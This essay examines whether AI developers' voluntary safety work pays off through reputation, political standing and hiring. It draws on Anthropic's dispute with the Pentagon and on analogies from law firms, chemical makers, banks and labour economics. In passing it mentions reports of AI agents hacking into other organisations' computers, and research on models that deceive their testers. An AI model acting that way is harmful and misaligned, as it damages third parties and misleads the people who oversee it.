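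The US government has given Anthropic little reward for its limits on military use. In August a federal court in California set aside one version of the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, because the law behind it covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version, based on a different law. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated its product, in the legal sense, by training restrictions into it, according to National Law Review. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but said the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November,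 according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The direct financial cost is small. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Contractors can still use Claude outside their defence work, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects (Fortune, 2026). The indirect cost could be larger, because a bank or a hospital may not want to depend on a supplier that is in open conflict with the White House.

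In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that the White House had worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had dismissed the concern. In February the government had made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic restricted its model too much. A developer could reasonably conclude that better safeguards would have prevented the export controls, which is a business reason to pay for them. It could also conclude that good relations with officials matter more than how tightly it restricts its models.

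### A reputation outlasts the spending

A reputation does not disappear when the conduct behind it stops. It behaves more like a stock that wears away unless the developer keeps adding to it. If a fraction *d* wears away each year and the developer adds nothing, the share left after *t* years is

(1 − d)^t

If *d* is 30%, a developer that stops all its reputation-building safety work has 70% of its reputation left after one year, 49% after two and 34% after three. Suppose its full reputation earns $100 million a year and the safety work needed to maintain it costs $60 million a year. The table shows what happens if the developer stops that work, assuming each year's earnings depend on the reputation left at the end of that year. All the figures are illustrative.

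| Year after the cut | Reputation left | Saved that year ($ million) | Earnings lost that year ($ million) | Total gain so far ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 49% | 60 | 51 | 39 |
| 3 | 34% | 60 | 66 | 33 |
| 4 | 24% | 60 | 76 | 17 |
| 5 | 17% | 60 | 83 | −6 |

The safety work cost $60 million a year and returned $100 million, but the developer is still better off for four years after cutting it. A manager who expects to leave within three years would gain from the cut, and so would one who thinks the race to build the most capable AI will be over by then. The developer can also cut safety spending for a year to pay for a big training run and hope to rebuild its reputation afterwards, though customers who noticed might not forgive it.

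A durable reputation is more tempting to neglect than one that fades quickly. If 60% of the reputation wore away each year and the costs stayed the same, a developer that neglected it would break even in the first year and lose money from the second. If only 10% wore away each year, the annual saving would exceed the annual loss for eight years.

The delay also makes the value of safety work hard to see from inside a company. A developer that cuts its safety budget in January may still have a good year. Its managers may then decide that customers never cared about safety, when those customers are still relying on what they learned about the company two years ago. Managers may also overestimate the return on safety spending. A developer's good reputation in 2026 may come from work it did in 2023, so its current sales are weak evidence that its current safety spending is profitable.

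The 30% rate is an assumption, and different kinds of reputation probably fade at different rates. Claude lost its lead in the app store quickly. ChatGPT was back in first place by mid-March, according to 9to5Mac, although Claude was still second, far above its position in January. If Zou is right that trust comes mainly from use, trust among existing customers may last as long as the product keeps working well, and it would depend little on safety work they never see. A serious accident or an openly broken promise could also destroy in a week a reputation that would otherwise take years to fade.

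### Why the return could shrink

Rivals can reduce the return on a careful developer's safety work by matching it, as they would in a successful race to the top. If every developer let in outside testers, for example, none would stand out for doing so, but all would at least be testing. Rivals can also reduce the return by merely claiming equivalent safeguards, if customers believe them. The careful developer would then lose its advantage without any improvement in safety.

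Competition could arguably make trust more valuable. Rolfes told Morningstar that cheap open models from the chipmaker Nvidia could put pressure on Anthropic's prices, and that the company would have to stand out through better products, closer customer relationships and "trusted performance". When models are about equally capable, a buyer may well choose the supplier it trusts more. But businesses that buy trusted performance want a model that does the job reliably and keeps their data private, which is mostly safety work that customers already pay for.

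The return also shrinks when outsiders cannot verify the work. A customer can check in an afternoon whether Claude writes good code, but has no practical way to check whether Anthropic looked hard enough for signs that Claude deceives its testers. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must periodically report how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. An outsider cannot judge from such descriptions whether a company's models are safe, and a careless company can write them too.

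Developers also have a legal reason to disclose less. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If lawyers persuade a careful developer to keep quiet about the flaws it finds, the public will find it harder to distinguish that developer from a careless one. Embedded evaluators could help if they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

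Critics can also dismiss a developer's calls for strict rules as an attempt to hurt smaller competitors. The newsletter Newcomer says this tactic has a long history but is the wrong explanation for Anthropic, which has long worried about AI. A company's best answer to such critics is probably a long record of costly conduct, which a new developer does not have.

A reputation for safety can even become a political liability, and after the events of February this risk is not remote. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists some of the possibilities the company raises. The government could investigate Anthropic, enforce rules against it that similar companies do not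 face, or treat it worse when awarding contracts and deciding on visas for its staff.

Political hostility would affect some safety work more than the rest. A developer that wanted to avoid this hostility could stop lobbying for regulation and keep testing its models in private. That would protect the research but remove much of the publicity that made it profitable. Limits on what a model will do are harder to hide because customers run into them. The appeals court's ruling also allows the Pentagon to treat such limits as a security risk, whatever the developer's reasons. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic says it expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy. This is mild evidence that it has motives besides reputation, or that it expects the political climate to change.

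The return will also shrink if people lose interest in AI risk, though at the moment they seem to be gaining it. Mint attributes the recent public attention to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, which followed repeated reports of AI agents hacking into other organisations' computers. The related fight over data centres gives some idea of how fast AI has become a political issue. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* cites CNN's finding that nearly 8% of video campaign advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier.

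Public attention does not automatically reward careful developers. Many of the voters in Engadget's account are worried about electricity prices and jobs, and testing models thoroughly does not reduce a developer's electricity use. These voters may come to dislike all AI companies equally. If they do, a developer gains little from being more careful than its rivals, although it still has a reason to avoid causing a disaster.

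Attention was rising in the autumn of 2026, so developers that believe in safety work and developers that only want credit for it both had reason to do more of it. Any increase in spending during that period is therefore not enough to distinguish the two groups or to determine what happens after attention fades. The surge of downloads in March did fade, but within about two weeks, too soon for a company to rethink its safety budget.

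## What firms in other industries did when voluntary work stopped paying

Law firms, chemical makers and banks have all run voluntary programmes long enough for the rewards to change. Their records are hard to interpret because a firm may cut voluntary work when it does less for the firm's reputation, when money is short or when politicians start to punish firms for it. Only the first case directly tests whether the work depended on that benefit to reputation.

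### Free legal work at large law firms

Large US law firms do millions of hours of free ("pro bono") work a year for clients such as asylum seekers, tenants facing eviction and civil rights groups. The American Bar Association suggests in its model rules that each lawyer give at least 50 hours a year, but sets no penalty for giving less. Pro bono work resembles unpaid safety work because both mainly take up the time of highly paid professionals whom rival employers would like to hire.

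Rankings help to sustain free legal work at large law firms. *The American Lawyer*, a trade magazine, ranks firms by how many free hours their lawyers average and by how many of their lawyers do more than 20. The results also count towards its list of the most successful firms, alongside revenue and the satisfaction of junior lawyers. Free cases also help firms recruit, because they give junior lawyers time in court that they rarely get when a paying client has millions at stake. Many firms count free hours towards the targets that decide bonuses, so junior lawyers can take these cases without losing pay.

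The 2008 recession cut the law firms' revenue but didn't change the rankings much. Pro bono hours stayed close to their peak through 2009 and fell in 2010, when paying work was starting to recover. If a shortage of money had caused the drop, hours would probably have fallen earlier. More likely, firms gave up little revenue by letting lawyers with few paying cases work for free, and gave up more once clients returned. Firms had also laid off many lawyers by 2010, which would have reduced total hours even if each remaining lawyer did as much free work as before.

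AI developers in 2026 have more demand than they have computing power to meet, the opposite of law firms' position in 2009. An experiment on deceptive models therefore uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. If law firms are a guide, voluntary work is under more pressure in such a boom than in a slump, even though developers have more money.

Political pressure, by contrast, led some law firms to promise free work. In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several large firms whose clients, lawyers or hiring policies he objected to. The orders threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Paul Weiss got its order withdrawn after promising $40 million of free work for causes the administration also supported, such as help for veterans. Eight firms that had not received orders made similar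 deals, bringing the total to about $940 million. Four others sued, and federal judges struck down the orders against them.

These deals formally committed firms to a lot of free work, but groups that sue the government reported that large firms had become harder to recruit, especially for immigration cases. A firm can therefore report as many free hours as before while dropping the clients who most need a powerful lawyer. An AI developer under similar pressure could keep its safety budget the same size but move money from politically sensitive work, such as research on military uses of AI, to work that officials don't object to.

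### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The US chemical industry began its best-known voluntary programme because the public had come to distrust every company in the industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, in a National Academies Press book, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

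The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to work continually at reducing waste, but could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

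*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme's members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Its data came from the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

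A simple count of pounds emitted would have been misleading, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility they then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

where the expected figure is what a facility of that size in the same part of the industry typically emitted that year. A firm's score is the average for its facilities, with larger ones counting for more.

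Firms were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining, by a small but statistically significant amount. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect. The safest reading is that the study found no evidence that membership helped and some evidence that it slowed improvement.

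The whole industry became much cleaner, with toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half over the decade. But the acceleration after 1990 came mainly from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox estimate from firm-level data that the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. One interpretation they offer is that the programme turned public attention towards companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, or improved in ways that emissions data do not capture, such as preparing for accidents.

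This happened because all the companies shared the industry's reputation. A member that did little still got the badge and could leave the expense of real improvement to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Neither a shortage of money nor political hostility is a good explanation, because members and non-members were in the same industry in the same years, and the threat of new regulation gave companies a reason to take part. The industry also still badly needed a better reputation. AI developers face the same temptation to leave the expense to others.

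The programme later became stricter. By 2002 it had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the industry's reply to the study in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, found this change remarkable in an industry that was struggling financially at the time. King and Lenox's research may have contributed, since a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* gave it a direct role in improving the programme.

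Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident, is widely credited with making US reactors safer. King and Lenox note that the institute had fewer companies to supervise and that regulation reduced competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed it. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

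### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The banks' climate alliance faced a sharper change in politics. It began in April 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative, UNEP FI. Its members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

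ESG Dive (2025) reports that six of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's largest American members, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, left between late December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump's election but before he took office. Canada's six largest banks had left by the end of January. In April the alliance dropped its requirement that members aim strictly to limit global warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left during the summer. On 27 August the steering group called a vote on ending the membership model, which UNEP FI (2025) presented as a response to members' views. The alliance closed on 3 October.

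Increased political pressure is the best explanation for the first departures. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, and AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the departures from Trump's victory. The American banks left before the new administration could act against them, so the expectation of trouble seems to have been enough. Lack of money is a poor explanation because membership cost a large bank very little, although meeting the alliance's targets could be expensive if it meant turning down profitable oil and gas business.

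It is less clear how much membership could still improve a bank's reputation. Jeanne Martin of ShareAction, a group that campaigns for responsible investment, told ESG Dive that public support for climate action remained high. If she is right, the banks left because they had come to care more about a different audience, not because the public had lost interest. But the reputational value of membership must have fallen after January, because an alliance without the biggest American banks was less impressive and its remaining members were easier to single out. In this case, the political drawbacks of membership grew first and probably caused its reputational benefit to shrink.

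The alliance's work did not necessarily end when it closed. UNEP FI still publishes the guidance and says its materials have helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector-specific net-zero targets. Any bank can keep its own targets. But the new edition refers to banks in general instead of the alliance's signatories, so no bank has signed up to it. The number of targets does not show whether the banks lent less to polluters, either before or after the alliance closed.

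For AI developers, the antitrust allegation is the most worrying part of this history. An agreement between rivals to delay their models would be easier to attack on antitrust grounds than shared climate guidelines, because it would directly restrict what customers could buy. King and Lenox also mention that antitrust rules often limit how far companies can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. A developer that holds back only if its rivals do is therefore relying on the kind of arrangement that politicians can most easily attack.

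### Does good conduct depend on spare cash?

A third cause, lack of money, is easier to study across many companies than in any one industry. Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012), in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, a working paper, argue that firms do good largely when they can afford it. In their mathematical model, a firm divides its cash between productive capital, K, and good works, G, and cannot spend more than the cash available to it, Γ:

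K + G ≤ Γ

The first machines a firm buys are extremely productive, so a very poor firm spends everything on capital. Above a certain level of cash, it begins to spend on good works too. Once it has all the capital and good works it wants, extra cash changes neither. To illustrate with invented figures, a firm with $50 million might spend nothing on good works, a firm with $100 million might spend $10 million, and a firm with $200 million might spend $20 million and keep whatever is left after buying capital in the bank. The pattern is the same whether managers expect good works to be profitable or simply enjoy them.

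To test this, Hong and colleagues used data on the large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2008. A ratings firm, KLD, gave each company a point for every strength, such as generous charitable giving, and for every concern, such as toxic emissions. The researchers measured a company's goodness as its strengths minus its concerns. Companies with easier access to money scored higher. A one-standard-deviation improvement in a company's bond rating went with a score 0.45 points higher, about a fifth of the usual variation between companies.

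That correlation could arise because well-run companies have both good credit and good conduct. Hong and colleagues therefore looked at the internet bubble of 1996 to 2000, when high share prices made it cheap for almost any company to raise money. They left out technology companies and sorted the rest by how short of money they had been in 1991 and 1992. The scores of the companies that had been short of money rose relative to the others during the bubble and fell back afterward, when money became tighter. A steady trend cannot explain both the rise and the fall.

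Goodness also responded to the bubble more strongly than ordinary investment did. By one measure, companies that had been short of money raised their research and development by about 14% of the average and their capital spending by only about 3%. The first result was borderline statistically significant, and the second could be chance. Hong and colleagues conclude that good works are not core to these businesses. If AI developers treat unpaid safety work the same way, it will be among the first things they cut when investors provide less money.

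Evidence from the financial crisis seems to point the other way. In *Strategic management during the financial crisis*, Flammer and Ioannou (2021) compared American companies with large debts falling due just before or just after August 2007, when the cost of borrowing jumped. The 382 companies in the first group could renew their loans at the old rates. The 288 in the second had to pay about 9.8% instead of 5.8%, which took roughly 6% of their annual profits. Companies had typically agreed the due dates years earlier, so which group a company fell into was close to random.

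The unlucky companies cut their workforces by 2.3% compared with the others, and also cut spending on buildings and equipment. Their research spending and KLD scores hardly changed. Flammer and Ioannou's main measure, which counts only KLD strengths, differed by 0.013 points between the two groups, against an average of about 1.7. Allowing for statistical error, the data are hard to reconcile with a fall in scores of more than about 8%. The scores held up even among the companies with the most debt to renew, where the extra interest took about 18% of profits.

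However, KLD scores are a crude measure of spending. Each strength is scored as present or absent, so a company that halved its charitable budget might keep its point. Companies do not publish what they spend on social responsibility, and Flammer and Ioannou acknowledge that the score measures it only indirectly. Their comparison also ends in 2009, when a company that had cut its efforts in 2008 might still have had a good rating. The bubble study follows the same ratings for longer and finds that they changed.

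The two results are compatible if companies regard part of their good conduct as necessary and part as a luxury. They would add the luxuries during a long boom and drop them when it ends, but keep the necessary part when interest costs suddenly rise. Flammer and Ioannou have some evidence for this. When debt became more expensive, scores fell by a net amount of about 0.12 points, or 7% of the average, at companies that sold mainly to other businesses, whose buyers tend to decide on price and performance. Scores did not fall at companies that sold to the public.

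This is bad news for developers that earn most of their revenue from businesses, as Anthropic does. But Flammer and Ioannou did not examine how much each company depended on scarce staff, and a developer might protect safety work to keep its researchers even if its customers were indifferent.

Companies that cut staff and equipment but kept up research and social responsibility did better afterwards than companies that cut all four. Their return on assets in 2010 and 2011 was 2.8 percentage points higher. Flammer and Ioannou warn against treating this as cause and effect. Stronger companies may have been able to avoid more cuts.

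More money does not always lead to better conduct either. Rusinova, in *Access to finance and corporate social responsibility*, studied a law that made it cheaper for American companies to use profits they had earned abroad. Companies with good access to finance spent more on social responsibility, but those that had been short of money spent less. This does not fit Hong and colleagues' model, which predicts that companies short of money should increase such spending most. Perhaps these companies could suddenly afford profitable projects and put all their money into them.

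A very rich AI developer can still resemble a company short of money. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buy computing power worth several times its cash. If managers believe that the next training run will decide who leads the industry, they may never decide they have cash to spare for voluntary work.

### Which features went with survival

The voluntary programmes that worked best had an outsider who could punish failure. King wrote for the Tuck School of Business that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on independent checks. AI developers are only partly subject to such outside enforcement. A developer that fails the tests of embedded evaluators faces no automatic penalty. The US government's export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June show that it can act, but these were trade controls, not the work of a permanent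 safety inspectorate like the one that backs the nuclear industry's institute. The small number of frontier developers should make supervision easier, but intense competition makes it harder, since they can lose customers to less careful rivals in a way that nuclear utilities did not.

Voluntary work also lasted longer when it was useful to the business. Free cases helped law firms train and recruit lawyers, and companies that sold to the public kept up good conduct that the public might notice. AI safety research with weak commercial incentives, such as building deceptive models to study them, lacks this protection. The best business reason for funding it is probably that talented researchers want to do it.

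Individual work withstood political attack better than joint promises did. A bank could leave the climate alliance and keep its own climate targets, and a law firm could keep helping veterans while avoiding lawsuits against the government. For AI developers, private testing is likewise less exposed to political attack than public limits on military use or an agreement among developers to slow down.

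People who value voluntary work can protect it from shareholders if they control the company. Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money*, compared companies where shareholder proposals to tighten oversight of managers narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Social responsibility scores grew more slowly where the proposals passed. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the spending served managers rather than owners, as in the insider giving that Bénabou and Tirole describe. The founders' votes give Anthropic's safety spending some protection from such proposals, as long as the founders still want the work and can get the computing power for it.

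## What safety work is worth in hiring and keeping staff

A developer can recover part of the cost of its safety work if some of its staff prefer a careful employer, because they may accept less pay, stay longer or work harder. Economists have tested all of these effects, but mostly on data-entry workers, consultants and bank staff, so applying the results to AI researchers takes some guesswork.

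### Why a worker would accept less

Suppose two AI developers offer an engineer the same job at $1 million a year, and she chooses the one she trusts more to handle AI risk. If the other developer would have to add $30,000 to change her mind, her pay discount is about 3%. The economist Karine Nyborg compares an employer's good conduct to a fringe benefit, such as a pension or a company car, in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* (IZA World of Labor).

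One engineer's preference does not lower the market wage, though. As Nyborg points out, the wage falls only if enough workers have a strong enough preference. If a careful developer needs 1,000 people and only 300 suitable candidates would accept less pay, it must pay the other 700 the full market rate. It then saves nothing if it pays everyone in the same job the same. Negotiating with each recruit separately can save money on the 300, at least until they find out what their colleagues earn.

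Employers' missions differ as much as workers' preferences do. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, explains how workers and employers with the same mission find each other. An engineer who wants powerful AI as soon as possible is happiest at a developer that moves fast, and a worried engineer is happiest at a cautious one. Engineers matched in this way need smaller bonuses to work hard because they want the project to succeed. The theory also implies that safety work can drive people away, since a developer that delays its releases may lose engineers who want speed. The talent return on safety work is what remains after subtracting such losses.

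Nyborg and Kjell Arne Brekke added in 2008 that a responsible employer deters likely shirkers by paying a little less. Some people like to think of themselves as responsible, and they judge an action partly by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They will take a lower salary at a responsible firm, and they also tend to work properly when nobody is checking. The lower salary puts off applicants who care only about money, who are the most likely to shirk.

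This kind of screening is most useful where managers cannot easily observe effort, as in safety testing. A tester who spends a day looking for signs of deception and one who spends a month may both report finding none.

Nyborg describes a 2011 laboratory experiment that tested the idea. Participants in groups of three could keep a sum of money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each krone contributed returned only two-thirds of a krone to the contributor, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. Before playing, participants chose to join either a group whose members each received an extra 50 Norwegian kroner or one where the experimenters gave the 50 kroner to the Red Cross instead. People who chose the Red Cross groups contributed more and kept contributing as the game went on, while cooperation in the other groups soon collapsed.

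Wage data are consistent with workers accepting lower pay from socially responsible employers. Nyborg cites a 2004 study of Cornell University graduates and a 2013 study of more than 100,000 full-time employees in Norway. Both found that employers with a better reputation for social responsibility paid substantially less, after allowing for differences such as education. In Norway the gap existed almost entirely among men. However, Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, points out that less able workers may gravitate towards responsible employers, which would lower wages there even if nobody had agreed to take less.

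### Two experiments with online workers

Burbano avoided this problem by offering everyone the same job and varying only what they knew about the employer. In the first of two experiments, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. The job paid up to 30 cents for one minute of interpreting an image. Of the 434 workers in the final sample, 342 first read about the company's gifts to charity and 92 did not.

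Each worker then went through the possible payments cent by cent and marked the ones they would accept. The company picked an amount at random and gave the job only to workers who had agreed to it. Workers who overstated their minimum therefore risked losing a job they would have gladly done for the amount picked.

Workers who had read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. Burbano estimates the difference at about 12%, but it was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Workers with perfect ratings from past employers responded much more strongly. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up about 6 of those 7 cents. If the best AI researchers behave the same way, safety work is worth more than the average response suggests, because those researchers are the hardest to replace.

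The second experiment had a smaller sample but showed a larger effect. Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the other applicants.

A few very high bids account for part of that gap. When Burbano left out the highest and lowest 2% of bids and adjusted for applicants' characteristics, the difference shrank from $58 to $33. When she analyzed the logarithm of the bids, which also reduces the influence of extreme values, she reported a 33% difference, although her coefficient converts to about 28%. By chance, more of the applicants who saw the message lived in Asia and fewer in the United States. The message also promised customers an excellent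 service, and Burbano could not separate the effect of that promise from that of the rest of the message. The experiment is good evidence that such a message lowers bids, but the 44% estimate is probably too high.

### Good works as a sign of fair treatment

Workers may respond to an employer's good works as a sign of how they will be treated, without caring about the cause. Of the Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the charity message in Burbano's study, about 46% agreed that it was a sign of a trustworthy employer, and 45% that it was a sign the company would pay the promised bonus. Workers who took the message as a sign of good treatment asked for about 3 to 4 cents less than those who did not. Those who agreed that the charity made them feel good about the job did not ask for significantly less.

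These answers show only a correlation, as Burbano stresses, and workers gave them after they had named their price. But a trial among permanent staff points the same way. *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover* (Portocarrero and Burbano, 2023) describes a trial at a Latin American bank with nearly 20,000 employees. The bank randomly chose some new recruits to spend a day of their induction on a social project. Over roughly the next ten months, they were about half as likely to leave as the other recruits. Surveys suggested that the day made them think the bank treated people more fairly, and that this partly explained why they stayed. Identifying more strongly with the bank did not seem to explain it.

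If the same is true at AI developers, safety work can also help them hire and keep staff who aren't motivated by safety. An engineer who never thinks about catastrophe may still reason that a company that keeps its promises to the public will keep its promises about his shares. This makes safety work more valuable in hiring and keeping staff, but also easier to replace, because a developer could reassure this engineer for less money with a clear contract than with a laboratory for studying deceptive models.

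Online jobs are a poor model of AI research jobs. A freelancer bidding for a stranger's data-entry job has reason to worry about getting paid and very little information about the employer, so one paragraph about good intentions can change his opinion a lot. An AI researcher can ask friends who already work at the company. The researcher also has far more money at stake. A freelancer who bids $73 instead of $131 gives up $58 once, while a researcher who accepts 3% less than a $1 million salary gives up $30,000 every year.

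Charity is also unrelated to data entry, whereas safety work concerns the product that researchers build. Researchers might respond more strongly to safety work because those who are worried would feel partly responsible for any harm, or less strongly because safety tests may delay their projects or take computing power from them. Burbano suggests that effects might be greater in ordinary jobs, where people identify with their employer and their friends know where they work. Her experiments could not test this, and they do not justify applying either percentage to an AI developer's payroll.

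### Who applies and how well they work

Safety work could also pay for itself by attracting better applicants. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied. The researchers then randomly varied the hourly wage they offered, between $11 and $15, and whether they described the firm's work as socially oriented.

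Raising the wage from $11 to $15 increased the application rate by about 32%. Describing the firm as socially responsible increased it by 24% without any rise in pay. The two also worked well together, so an employer might gain more by combining social responsibility with high wages than by using it as an excuse to pay less.

In the second stage of the experiment, the people hired entered data through a website that recorded their speed, mistakes and breaks. All of them, however the firm had recruited them, saw the same changing mix of messages about its good works. This let Hedblom and colleagues separate the effect of the original advertisement from that of the later messages. The advertisement had attracted people who were already faster and more accurate. The messages made people work faster and take fewer breaks, whoever they were, without reducing the quality of their work.

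Hedblom and colleagues estimate that recruits who responded to the socially responsible advertisement cost the firm about 25% less for each unit of work. On that basis, a firm with at least 411 data-entry workers could profitably spend $1 million a year on good works, counting only the benefit of attracting better staff. Both figures come from a model fitted to the results, so they depend partly on its assumptions. A researcher's output is also much harder to measure than the number of correct entries in a spreadsheet.

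As the number 411 illustrates, the benefit of a social programme grows with the workforce, but its cost need not. A large developer can therefore justify a safety programme that a small one with equally idealistic staff could not afford.

### Who stays

The closest parallel to researchers who do safety work themselves comes from a management consultancy. Bode, Singh and Rogan (2015), in *Corporate social initiatives and employee retention*, studied a scheme in which consultants could spend time on projects for charities and development organisations. Clients paid reduced fees, and consultants gave up some salary and perks during a project. According to Snoeren in an article for Bocconi University, they worked for half their normal pay, and there was still a long waiting list.

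The firm's records covered 10,634 employees over more than six years. *Corporate Social Initiatives Facilitate Employee Retention* (2016), the researchers' own summary, reports that employees who took part in the scheme were up to 32% less likely to leave than comparable colleagues. Those who joined might already have been more loyal, so the researchers matched them with colleagues of similar age, sex and length of service. A survey at the firm also found that the employees keenest to join were more likely than others to be thinking of leaving, which makes it harder to argue that the scheme merely attracted loyal people.

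The benefit was weaker for projects of six months or more, and it disappeared among consultants who went to distant emerging markets, some of whom lost touch with their colleagues. An AI developer might get a similar benefit by letting engineers spend a few months on its safety team. But the 32% applies to people who did the projects themselves, and there is little reason to expect as large a benefit among engineers who only know that the safety team exists.

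In *When Values Align*, Rice and Schiller (2023) estimated how staff respond to their employer's good works when they take no part in them. They used the LinkedIn profiles of about 1.4 million Americans who worked for listed companies. Companies that already had a charitable foundation could give money quickly after a foreign disaster, while those without one often could not. Rice and Schiller compared how departures changed at the two kinds of company after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the earthquakes in Sichuan in 2008 and Haiti in 2010, none of which directly affected the staff in the study.

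The annual chance of leaving fell by 0.77 to 1.04 percentage points more at the companies with foundations, a relative reduction of 5.9% to 8%. Staff who had done voluntary work responded about 1.6 times as strongly to the donations. The response was also stronger among people with advanced degrees or better job prospects elsewhere. Rice and Schiller found similar results in a separate check that used patents to follow the careers of some 400,000 inventors, who resemble AI researchers much more than freelance typists do.

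The method assumes that departures at the two kinds of company would otherwise have followed the same trend. If that assumption holds, the result is probably the best available guide to how a whole workforce responds. But some engineers think that safety work slows them down for no good reason, whereas hardly anyone objects to helping earthquake victims.

### When good works put workers off

An employer's good works can also make staff behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people and told some of them about the employer's good works. Telling them increased the number who cheated by 24%. Some took their advance payment and never finished the job, and others claimed they could not read images they were supposed to transcribe, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. When the employer presented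 the good works as done on the workers' behalf, the number who cheated rose by 30%.

List and Momeni attribute the result to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad. List acknowledged to the news site Mic that remote workers looking for extra cash may differ from full-time staff. The result still conflicts with the experiment by Hedblom and colleagues, including List, in which messages about good works made people more diligent. The opportunity to cheat or the details of the message may explain the difference. Developers would be safest assuming that safety work does not dependably affect how hard staff work, and that its value lies in attracting and keeping them.

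Workers also care about why an employer does good. Cassar and Meier (2017), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, argue that workers infer their employer's intentions from its good works, and that what they infer can be unfavorable. Staff who decide that a charity drive is just a way to get more work out of them may trust the company less. A developer that defends its safety budget internally as a cheap way to recruit could therefore lose some of the benefit it expects.

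If a developer cuts its safety work when a reputation for safety becomes less profitable, staff will conclude that the work was for show, and its value in hiring and keeping them will fall along with its value to the developer's reputation. If the developer continues the work, staff will have more reason to believe that it is sincere, and its value in hiring and keeping them could rise. The developer would still lose whatever part of that value came from staff enjoying working for an admired company.

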